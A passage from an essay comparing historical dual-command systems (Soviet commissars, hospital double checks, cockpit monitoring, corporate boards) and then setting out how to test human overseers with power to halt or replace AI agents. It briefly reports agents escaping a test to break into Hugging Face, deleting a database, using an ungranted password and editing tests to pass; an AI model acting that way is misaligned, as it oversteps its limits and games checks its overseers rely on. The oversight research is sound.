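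The purge removed many experienced officers in the same years that commissars returned, so the poor results against Finland could reflect either change, or both. Officers' caution also has rival explanations. In *On the True Causes of the Lack of Initiative among Red Army Commanders*, Smirnov (2011) rejects the common view that the purge made them passive, and attributes their lack of initiative to poor education, bureaucratic management and the political system.

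The most serious obstacle is that governments chose when to have commissars. They introduced them when they distrusted their officers, and the Soviet Union restored them in 1941 when its army was losing. Poor results were therefore partly a cause of dual command. This selection problem can be large enough to make dual command look harmful even if it helped.

Suppose that commissars help every unit they join. Distrusted units win 30% of their battles without one and 40% with one, and trusted units win 60% without and 65% with. But the government sends most of its commissars to the units it distrusts:

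| | With commissars | Without commissars |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted units | 32 wins in 80 battles | 6 wins in 20 battles |
| Trusted units | 13 wins in 20 battles | 48 wins in 80 battles |
| All units | 45 wins in 100 battles | 54 wins in 100 battles |

Units with commissars win less often overall, even though trusted and distrusted units both do better with one. A historian who could separate the two groups would find the benefit, but it is hard to tell from records written under Stalin which units were distrusted.

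The change to single command between 1925 and 1931 looks more promising, because it reached different units at different times, so a researcher could compare units that had already changed with those that had not yet. But the party started with units whose commanders it trusted. Those commanders may have had better equipment or easier relations with headquarters, or less military training than the old tsarist officers, so the comparison could make single command look either better or worse than it was.

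Dual command plausibly caused delay and confusion, as its critics argue, and the Soviet government eventually acknowledged the danger. But no study has measured how much harm they did, or compared that harm with the mistakes and betrayals that commissars prevented.

### What differs with an AI agent

An organisation that uses AI agents can avoid the selection problem because, unlike an army, it can repeat the same task under the same conditions. It can run the same version of an agent many times and randomly assign overseers to some of the runs. The problem returns if the organisation relies on its ordinary records, because it will probably assign overseers to its riskiest tasks and least reliable agents. Supervised runs could then fail more often even if every overseer helped.

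Commissars watched for disloyalty among people who might secretly support the enemy, while most overseers of AI agents watch for mistakes. A commander also knew that a bad report could get him removed from his post or, in 1937, killed. An AI agent has no career to protect, so supervision may not cause the loss of initiative that critics describe, but it would still cause delay.

AI agents can also receive conflicting orders. If a user tells an agent to continue and an overseer tells it to stop, the agent may follow whichever instruction came last. Software can prevent this more reliably than a military order could, by keeping the agent halted until the overseer lifts the halt. This gives the overseer the final say over stopping without giving the two people equal authority over everything else.

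Trotsky's narrow veto may be the most useful part of the Soviet design. An overseer who cannot judge an agent's database code may still notice that the agent is using a password nobody gave it, and could be allowed to stop the agent only on that ground. This would limit how often a less expert overseer interrupts good work. It would not help with authorised actions that turn out to be terrible ideas, such as the command that deleted Grigorev's database. It would also be hard to keep the veto narrow, since commissars often used theirs more widely.

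## How do firms, hospitals and cockpits test their dual controls?

The Soviet government never assigned commissars at random, so nobody can say how much difference they made. Researchers have tested some other forms of dual control more carefully, by randomly assigning people in laboratories to decide alone or in pairs, observing nurses on hospital wards, and comparing the records of airlines and companies.

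### Two signatures in the laboratory

Many firms and public offices follow the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree before a decision takes effect. One of its purposes is to prevent corruption. If 30% of officials would take a bribe and each decides independently, someone who needs two signatures will find both officials willing only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Economists use a bribery game to test the four-eyes principle, under which two people must agree on a decision. A participant who plays a business can offer money to another who plays an official, and the official can keep the money and do the business a favour. Each favour costs other participants money, and the players run a small risk that the experimenters will exclude them. Researchers compare an official who decides alone with two who must agree.

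Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found more corruption with the principle, which requires two officials to decide together, than without it. Arguments about making money dominated the participants' messages and crowded out concern for other people, which may explain the result. Each official could talk the other into corruption, so the simple arithmetic, which assumes independent decisions, does not apply.

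Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption, including Schikora's, and one in which it reduced corruption. The one that found a reduction, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), applied the principle to the people offering the bribe. The principle made no difference when they played once, but led to fewer bribes when they played repeatedly.

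Corruption can also become more likely the longer people cooperate in a potentially corrupt relationship, according to evidence cited by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022). People may justify cheating as a way to help their partner. In one dice game, the first player reports a roll, the second sees the report and then rolls, and both earn money if the second reports the same number. Honest players would match about 17% of the time, but pairs reported a match in roughly 80% of rounds. People who made both rolls themselves reported a match in roughly 55%.

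Random assignment makes these experiments fairly good evidence about how their participants behaved. But both officials in the bribery game profit from the bribe, while the overseer of an AI agent usually gains nothing when the agent does harm. The results apply more directly to an overseer who earns a bonus for every task the agent finishes and so would profit from letting doubtful work through.

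### Double checks in hospitals

A second nurse checks a medicine mainly to catch honest mistakes. In an independent double check, each nurse works out separately whether the drug, dose and other details are right. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by handing over a syringe and saying it holds 5 millilitres. The second nurse may then see what she expects and miss a mistake.

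Hospitals adopted double checks long before anyone had good evidence that they work. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 investigated whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

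Even where double-checking has reduced errors, the gain has sometimes been small for the time it took. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. A time study on a geriatric ward estimated that single-checking would save about 17 hours per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures imply about 20 hours of nursing time for each error prevented.

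Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Her case draws heavily on two studies she led. In the first, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Apart from timing errors, the study counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so the error rates were high.

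| Hospital policy on double checks | Doses | Errors per 100 doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 3,563 | 72 | 71 |
| Optional | 1,577 | 29 | 37 |

The policy called for independent checks, but nurses made them for only 1% of the doses that required one, and made primed checks for 93%. The study's evidence is therefore almost entirely about primed checks.

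It also had few doses to compare them with, because only 231 of the 3,563 had an incomplete double check or none. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double check. But the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Nurses may also have skipped checks on doses that differed from the rest. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses don't double-check.

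Optional checks did better, with 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, which supports Westbrook's view that nurses can judge when they need help. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, so some of the benefit may have come from having more time. The analysis adjusted for this, but it couldn't adjust for every difference between hurried and careful nurses.

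Her other study, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), was a randomised trial in which 82 nurses worked in pairs through two-hour simulations, giving medicines that contained planted errors. Each pair used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. Double checks caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single checks, but took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

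Double checks helped only nurses with at least five years' experience, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% of errors with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, Westbrook reports that nurses overwhelmingly considered independent double checks impractical on a busy ward, and the Sydney observations suggest they were right.

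### How two checkers come to rely on each other

Two independent checkers who each miss 33.7% of errors would both miss 11.4% of them (0.337 × 0.337), so together they would catch 88.6%. The pairs in the trial caught 77.7%, so they improved on a single checker by only about half as much as independent pairs should. Two nurses checking independently would get the same result if each caught only about 53% of errors.

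Part of the shortfall may have arisen because both nurses missed the same hard-to-notice errors. But the nurses also seem to have checked less well because they had a partner. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, but that figure seems to describe each nurse separately, since the pair as a whole caught more.

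Loafing can happen even when both people want to catch every error. Suppose one dose in 20 contains an error, and catching it is worth 100 to each nurse, whoever catches it. A careful check finds 80% of errors and a quick one finds 30%, but the careful check takes extra effort, which a nurse counts as a loss of 2. A nurse who works alone gains an average of 0.05 × 100 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2.5 per dose from checking carefully. This is more than 2, so she makes the effort.

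When a nurse has a partner, her care matters only if the partner misses the error. A quick partner misses 70% of errors, so the gain from care falls to 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75. A careful partner misses 20%, so it falls to 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Care is not worth the effort in either case, so both nurses check quickly. Together they catch 1 − 0.7² = 51% of errors, whereas one careful nurse alone would catch 80%.

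The hospital can solve this by holding each nurse responsible for her own check. If the 100 depends on whether she finds the error herself, care is worth 2.5 again, and two careful nurses catch 96%. This requires each nurse to record her answer before she sees the other's. A person who approves an AI agent's actions after an automatic filter has passed them is also tempted to check quickly, and the same remedy would help.

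In hospitals, by contrast, many practitioners think the main purpose of double-checking is to share responsibility, according to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, an article on medication safety. Rank can weaken the check further, because a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. In an earlier simulation by Douglass and colleagues, the second nurse sometimes wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

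Two people can talk through a step and both miss a mistake in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step and did not see that it was wrong.

### Challenging the captain

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and the flying. The monitoring pilot should point out mistakes and, if necessary, take control. But the captain has final authority over the flight, so when the captain is flying and makes a mistake, the monitoring pilot has to correct a superior.

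The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge another's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. If they flew equally often, such an accident was at least four times as likely when the captain was flying.

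This suggests that first officers often hesitate to correct a captain, though captains may also choose to fly in the most difficult conditions. The 31 accidents can't be used to estimate how often monitoring fails, because a study of crashes leaves out every flight on which a first officer spoke up and the plane landed safely. The investigators also knew how each flight had ended, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time. Better monitoring could prevent only some accidents. GAO's *Human Factors*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of the major airlines' accidents that the safety board investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995.

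A NASA study of ordinary flights, published in 2010, provides some of the missing comparison. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed crews from the cockpit on 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from proper procedure. The crews caught only about 18% of them. Most were minor, so the study shows that the second pilot often lets small errors pass, though crews may catch a larger share of dangerous ones.

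In a flight simulator study published in 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen had captains pretend to become incapacitated while landing in poor weather. In about a quarter of the trials, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer had not taken over. The first officers had working controls and the authority to use them, so this is unusually direct evidence that people with the power to replace someone may not use it in time.

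Airlines responded to such failures with crew resource management, which teaches captains to welcome challenges and first officers to make them clearly. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended, but the researchers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an airline might wait decades to learn whether its training had halved them, so most studies measure what crews know and do.

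### Boards and party committees

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive. Researchers can't assign strict and lenient boards to companies at random, so they mostly compare company records. In *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2011), Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash examined companies where most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees, which oversee the accounts, executive pay and appointments.

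These companies relied more on performance when deciding whether to replace the chief executive. They also gave executives less excess pay and manipulated their reported earnings less. But they made worse acquisitions and innovated less, and judging by their market value, these harms seemed to outweigh the benefits. Faleye and colleagues conclude that directors who monitor intensely give weaker strategic advice and make managers more short-sighted. This resembles the loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model. However, a company may also tighten its monitoring because it already has problems.

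A change in the rules can reduce this uncertainty. In 2003, the main US stock exchanges began requiring most companies to have a majority of independent directors. Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. The companies that had to change became more likely to dismiss their chief executives for poor results. Since those companies did not choose the rule, the comparison is better evidence that the boards' independence caused the difference. It doesn't show that the additional dismissals improved the companies' results.

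Boards sometimes dismiss chief executives for bad luck. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 changes of chief executive and found that boards were more likely to dismiss someone after the whole industry had done badly. A company that has had an unusually bad year will also probably recover somewhat whoever runs it. An improvement after a replacement is therefore weak evidence that the replacement helped, unless it is compared with results at similar companies that kept their chief executives. The same is true when someone replaces an AI agent after a few bad runs.

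Chinese state-owned companies have a Communist Party committee alongside their managers, much as the army has commissars alongside its commanders. Some committee members also sit on the board or hold senior management posts. In a 2004 study of listed companies, Eric Chang and Sonia Wong found from survey data that companies tended to perform worse where the party committee had more power over decisions. In a 2013 study, Ma Lianfu, Wang Yuanfang and Shen Xiaoxiu found that party involvement was associated with more surplus employees but less excess pay for executives.

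Profit alone is a poor measure of these committees, because a party that wants to protect jobs may accept surplus employees even though they reduce profits. The committees also present the same selection problem as commissars, since the party may involve itself most in companies that have political duties or are already in difficulty.

### When Stalin's officials punished and when they assisted

A board that dismisses an executive because of an industry-wide slump blames a person for bad conditions. Markevich examines a similar problem in the Soviet economy in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. When a factory missed its plan, the manager might have shirked, or the plan might have been impossible with the materials available. Punishing the manager or sending more materials would help only if it addressed the actual cause.

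In Markevich's model, the manager knows whether the plan is possible but the ruler does not. If an order is important enough, the ruler's best response to a failure is to both punish the manager and provide assistance. For less important orders, the ruler sometimes punishes and sometimes combines assistance with a threat. Assistance alone doesn't work, because a manager who sees that the plan is impossible has already stopped trying.

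Markevich tested these predictions on the formerly secret records of the Party Control Commission, which investigated failures to carry out orders. The commission could reprimand managers, expel them from the party or send them to court. It could also help managers, as in March 1934, when it proposed that the chemical industry's administrators reallocate 200 tons of sulphur to one plant. Markevich coded 507 decisions from six years between 1934 and 1951.

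| The commission's response | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Threat and assistance | 34.9% |
| Punishment alone | 27.8% |
| Punishment and assistance | 18.2% |
| Threat alone | 14.4% |
| Assistance alone | 4.7% |

The three most common responses are the ones the model predicts. The commission combined punishment and assistance somewhat more often in the defence industry (23.5%) than elsewhere (18.6%), as expected if defence orders mattered more. The model doesn't explain the threats made without assistance. Many of these were made in 1944, when the war left the government with few resources to hand out.

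Changes over time are harder to interpret. The share of cases ending in punishment alone rose from 4.7% in 1940 to 89.2% in 1948. Markevich suggests that the government had to rebuild its reputation for severity after the war. But theft and fraud also rose from 2 of 127 cases in 1940 to 24 of 37 in 1948, and the commission had less reason to help a thief. This can't explain the whole increase, because even if all 24 ended in punishment alone, at least 9 of the other 13 cases did too.

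The records cover only the commission's decisions in the cases it took up. Over seven months in 1940 and 1941, its ruling bureau received 789 reports from its regional officials and made decisions on 83 of them. Markevich did not measure whether production improved afterwards, so the study can't show whether punishment or assistance worked better. In one case the study describes, the commission's help did not speed up the construction of an ammunition plant.

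The party had set up a separate commission partly because it feared local party organisations would side with the factories they dealt with every day. Karg and colleagues' evidence suggests the fear was reasonable. Placing any overseer permanently beside the people they check carries the same risk, although the overseer learns a lot by being there.

### Three ways to measure the same practice

The randomised trial of double-checking found a benefit, but direct observation in Sydney found no clear benefit from required checks. Westbrook also cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks. Its records covered nearly 38,000 high-risk doses over 40 months and showed no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay.

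These results can all be right. The trial measured proper independent checks by nurses who faced roughly one planted error for every two doses. Random assignment means the double checks probably caused the improvement, but such frequent errors may have made the nurses more alert than they would be at work. The trial is therefore better evidence of what double-checking can achieve than of its usual effect.

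Direct observation captures normal practice, including the shortcuts. Its main weakness is that nurses decide when to comply, so the doses they check may differ from the rest. Nurses may also work more carefully when someone is watching. The Sydney observers spent weeks on the wards first so nurses could get used to them, which should have reduced this effect but may not have removed it.

Hospital records cover many more doses at little cost, but they include only the errors that somebody notices and reports. The intensive care unit's reported errors affected far less than 1% of doses, while the Sydney observers counted about 72 errors per 100 doses that required a double check. The two hospitals defined errors differently, but the gap is so large that records must miss many errors. Better checking could raise the number of reported errors, because staff would notice more. *Medical error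 in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation detected errors more effectively than double-checking all drugs. But the units reported their own errors, so the difference may partly reflect how willing their staff were to report them.

Companies can sometimes avoid these problems by assigning authority at random, as the car-parts retailer did with its merchants' overrides. That was practical because each decision was small and the company made thousands of them. No company will dismiss chief executives at random, so evidence on boards will probably continue to come from records and occasional rule changes.

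## How should an overseer with removal power be tested on AI agents?

A company can assign overseers to an agent's runs at random. It can also copy an unfinished run and see how it would have ended, which nobody can do with a nurse or a general. Suppose a company wants an agent to handle supplier invoices and must decide whether to pay people to watch it. It could rebuild past invoice jobs in a test environment and assign each one at random to one of five arrangements, or arms:

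| Arm | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | Nothing until the run ends |
| Person alone | The whole task, without the agent |
| Watch and comment | See each step and send the agent comments, which it may ignore |
| Halt | The same, and stop the run, leaving the task unfinished |
| Halt and replace | The same, and hand the stopped task to a successor |

### Why each arm is needed

The best argument for testing both the agent and the person alone comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A company that compared its supervised agent only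 with its human staff could therefore see an improvement without learning that the agent did better unsupervised.

Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One research team tested several tasks with the same interface and equally accurate AI. People alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a person's score in the person-alone arm helps predict whether they will make a good overseer.

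In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, rather than stopping an agent midway. The meta-analysis therefore supports including both arms but doesn't reliably predict their results. An update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*), found the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, the arm a deployer most needs. Its figures are less certain because AI agents collected the data and the researchers checked only small samples.

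The other three arms separate the effects of the overseer's powers. If comments alone bring most of the benefit, the company may not need to grant removal power. The halt arm shows whether stopping runs prevents enough harm to make up for the unfinished work. The last arm shows how much of that work a successor can rescue. The company should choose the successor beforehand, because a skilled accountant and a second model could give opposite results.

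A good successor could also make a poor overseer look useful. To check for this, the company can stop some runs at random, as often as the overseers do, and give them to the same successor. Vasudev and colleagues made a similar comparison with their monitor on HotPotQA questions. The agent got 57% right alone and 51% with the monitor. It got 49% when interventions came at random at the monitor's usual rate, so the monitor's judgement had added very little.

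### What to record

For every run, the company should record the four measures of performance (success, harm, time and human hours) and any wrongful or missed stop. Runs that time out count as failures, and human hours include any spent finishing stopped tasks. Whoever scores the results should not know which arm a run came from. It also helps to save what the overseer looked at before each decision, because an overseer of a reliable agent can have an excellent record without reading anything. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their programming experiment that neither people's activity, nor their confidence, nor the correctness of the final result shows by itself whether they are really overseeing the agent.

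### How to tell whether a stop was wrongful

When the overseer presses stop, the test system saves the agent's context, files, databases and pending actions. The agent stops as usual, but a copy of the run continues in a sealed environment with a simulated bank and no real passwords. If the agent's task was to pay invoices and the copy pays them correctly, the stop was probably wrongful.

One copy isn't enough for a reliable test, because an agent's results vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. When they repeated all the tasks with identical settings, an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt.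 In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Continuing several copies of a stopped run is therefore better. If seven out of ten succeed, stopping the run gave up roughly a 70% chance of success, which the successor has to beat. One copy of each run is enough to estimate the share of wrongful stops across hundreds of stops, because the chance results largely cancel out.

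Missed stops need a different procedure, in which the company takes a run that failed without being stopped, returns a copy to an earlier point and gives it to the successor. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses a related method, applying the same recovery step at different points and measuring how often it rescues or harms the run. Some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.9% of them. The company should therefore also let the original agent continue from the same point, and credit the successor only with the difference between their results.

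Tests on copies of an agent are only as reliable as the simulation the copies run in. A simulated supplier may accept a refund request that a real one would refuse. The test environment must also contain the agents, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs alone, and the company wants to know whether an overseer lowers this to 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If s₁ and s₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent runs in each arm is

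n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)]/(s₁ − s₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131)/0.0009, or about 1,770 runs in each arm. Smaller differences need far more runs:

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 200 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 87% | 1,770 |
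| 89% | 14,750 |

If each run takes 20 minutes to watch, 1,770 runs take 590 hours of an overseer's time, for one arm.

A smaller trial could easily mislead the company. With 100 runs in each arm, the supervised runs would show a higher success rate more than a fifth of the time, even though the overseer lowers success by three points. A difference would have to reach about nine points to be statistically significant, so any significant fall would look roughly three times as large as the real one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing coding agents: in 28 to 44% of possible draws of three runs per agent, the weaker agent had the higher average. The paper advises basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

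The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but runs with the same overseer are not, because some people are more careful than others. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between overseers. If one person supervises m runs, they give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ at 0.05, 50 runs by one person give only as much as about 14 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related test questions could make the margin of error three times as large. For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to employ many overseers for a few runs each.

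### Using the same tasks twice

The company can reduce the number of runs by giving each task to both arms, with a different overseer in each so that nobody sees a task twice. An unusually hard invoice job then can't make one arm look worse. The number of pairs needed is 7.85 × (D − δ²)/δ², where D is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails, and δ is the difference in success rates between the arms.

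| Design | Pairs with different results | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm | Not applicable | 1,770 |
| Same tasks, separate runs | 15% | 1,300 |
| Copies of the same run | 7% | 600 |

The percentages are only examples, but they show why copies help. Two separate runs of a task can differ by chance before the overseer does anything, while copies are identical until the first intervention. If the overseer never intervenes in a run, it needs no second copy. This works only if being watched does not change what the agent does, for example by making it wait for approval.

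The company should check its test before trusting any comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself, where the true difference is zero, and includes conditions with a known effect. The company could likewise compare two sets of unsupervised runs, then add an overseer who stops a known share of good runs. If it hopes to conclude that oversight doesn't reduce performance, it should decide in advance the largest loss it would ignore, because a trial that finds no significant difference may just have been too small to detect one.

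### Planted faults

When an agent rarely fails, it is hard to measure how often overseers miss a failure. The company needs about 100 failures to estimate the share that overseers catch to within about 10 percentage points. An agent that fails 1% of the time would need 10,000 runs to produce that many, but 1,000 runs are enough if the company plants a fault in one run in ten. The planted faults should come from logs of real failures, because invented ones may be easier to notice.

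Planted faults distort the success rate, so the company must recalculate the results using the agent's normal failure rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that overseers stop 60% of failing runs and 5% of good ones, and the successor completes 70% of stopped tasks. In a test where 20% of runs fail, the overseers raise the success rate by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 7.2 percentage points. If only 2% of runs fail in real work, the same overseers lower the success rate by 0.6 points.

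This conversion assumes that overseers behave the same way in both settings. But frequent faults may make them unusually alert, like the nurses in the double-checking trial, and may lead them to stop more good runs. The company can measure this by randomly assigning overseers to different rates of planted faults, such as one run in ten and one in fifty. If the second group catches a smaller share of its faults, the share caught in real use is probably lower still.

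### What a 50-task pilot can establish

Vasudev and colleagues recommend that a company first run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each with and without interventions under matched conditions. The company uses the results to estimate the failure, recovery and disruption rates, and deploys the intervention only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. If the disruption rate exceeds the recovery rate, the researchers generally prefer running the agent several times and choosing the best finished result.

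In their own pilot, on ALFWorld, the estimated break-even rate was about 82%, below the agent's 89% failure rate, but that estimate rests on very few successes. The published rates are consistent with three runs of each task, in which the agent succeeded 16 times out of 150 and the monitor spoiled 9 of those successes. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from roughly 73% to 87%, even if the recovery rate is exactly right.

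On the same reading, the monitor rescued 16 failing runs and caused nine disruptions. That is encouraging, but a monitor with no net effect would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The pilot also seems to have exaggerated the benefit. Rolling back the agent's actions raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot, but the two rollback versions raised it by only 1.1 and 2.1 points in the full test of 202 tasks. Even with three runs of each task, the full test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

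A pilot is even less informative about a reliable agent. If the agent fails 5 of 50 tasks and the overseer rescues 2, the true recovery rate could be from about 12% to 77%. If the overseer spoils none of the 45 successes, the true disruption rate could still be 6%, enough to lower the success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

A pilot is much better at detecting large harms. The monitor reduced one agent's success on HotPotQA from 64% to about 38%, and about 54 runs in each arm are enough to detect a drop that large. A company can therefore use 50 tasks to reject a very harmful setup, but not to show that one with good results is harmless. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that a pilot on one kind of task is probably a poor guide to another.

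### Randomising each intervention

Comparing whole arms of an experiment shows whether an overseer helps on average, but not which actions are worth reviewing. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by randomising within each run. Whenever the agent proposes an action of a chosen kind, the system randomly either sends it to a reviewer or lets it go ahead. The run then continues, and the system randomises again at the next such action, so a single run can provide evidence about many decisions.

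Their basic measure is how much a review at one point changes the chance that the whole task succeeds, while later reviews remain random. To estimate it, they train a model on other runs to predict the final result with and without the review. They then correct its predictions using what actually happened. If m₁ and m₀ are the predicted results with and without review, and Y is the actual result, the score for one decision is

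- **reviewed:** m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁)
- **not reviewed:** m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀)

The 2 is there because each choice has a probability of one half. The average score over many decisions is the estimated effect.

For example, suppose the model predicts 70% success with a review and 60% without, but the true figures are 80% and 60%. A reviewed action scores 0.7 if the task succeeds and −1.3 if it fails, an average of 0.3. An unreviewed action scores −0.7 if the task succeeds and 1.3 if it fails, an average of 0.1. The average of the two is 0.2, which is the true effect, although the model predicted only 0.1. This method, called augmented inverse probability weighting, works even with a poor prediction model because the experimenters know the odds of the coin toss. A better model only makes the estimate more precise.

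A company may also want to know what would happen if it reviewed every order cancellation and nothing else. Few runs in the data will have followed that policy by chance. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effects of the other reviews and adjust each run's result to what it would have been under the policy. This also assumes that a formula the researchers chose correctly describes how the effect of a review varies with the situation.

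### Results and limits of the randomised method

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on two small agents, built on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed their actions. One benchmark was τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Reviews helped GPT-5 nano when it proposed to cancel an order or change the items in one, but their effect on payment changes was unclear. Reviewing Claude Haiku's actions that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing its requests for customers' account details helped.

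They also checked the extra assumption by running nine review policies directly, 456 times each. All nine showed a gain in both the direct runs and the estimates from the randomised data, and eight of the direct results fell within the estimate's margin of error. The company could therefore compare many policies using one set of randomised runs, although this check covered only one agent and one benchmark.

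In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing time and calculation actions raised the score by 1.8 points, with a margin of error from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing the tool that converts a date to a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). This is only a promising lead, because the study examined 49 overlapping groups of actions without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three groups would be expected to look significant by chance. The researchers recommend testing such leads in a new trial.

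A third experiment measured the harm that feedback can do. It randomly gave a coding agent feedback encouraging it to break the rules by editing its tests. This raised the rate of violations by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left. The margins of error for the two increases overlap, but an overseer with limited time might reasonably watch the last attempts most closely.

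The study did not test human overseers, and its reviewer could approve an action, replace it or ask the customer a question, but could not take the agent off the task. The method also assumes that one run doesn't affect another. That is reasonable for a model that starts afresh each time, but a person who has just caught a wrong account number will look for more in later runs.

A deployer could adapt the method to halts by randomising whether a stop takes effect. When the overseer presses stop, their screen closes, but in half the cases the agent secretly carries on. Comparing the two halves shows what the stops achieved, without copying anything. This is safe only in a test environment, or for tasks where a failure does little damage.

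### When a result expires

A test result applies to the agent, tasks and overseers that were tested. In the earlier example where a replacement finished the stopped tasks, the break-even failure rate is about 3.4%, so the same overseer would lower the success rate of a new model that fails only 3% of the time.

The recovery and disruption rates would probably change too, since a new model may make subtler mistakes or react as badly to interruptions as MiniMax did. The company can cheaply rerun the agent-alone arm for every new version because it needs no overseers. But that arm measures only the failure rate, so a new model also calls for at least a new pilot with people. A major change to the agent's tools, instructions or tasks is also a good reason to repeat the pilot.

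A two-week trial tests overseers while they are fresh and know they are being studied, before they have had much time to develop the approval fatigue that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes. The company should therefore keep planting occasional faults after the trial ends, even if the agent hasn't changed, and compare the share that overseers catch across periods. To detect a fall in that share from 70% to 50% with 80% power, it needs about 90 planted faults in each period.
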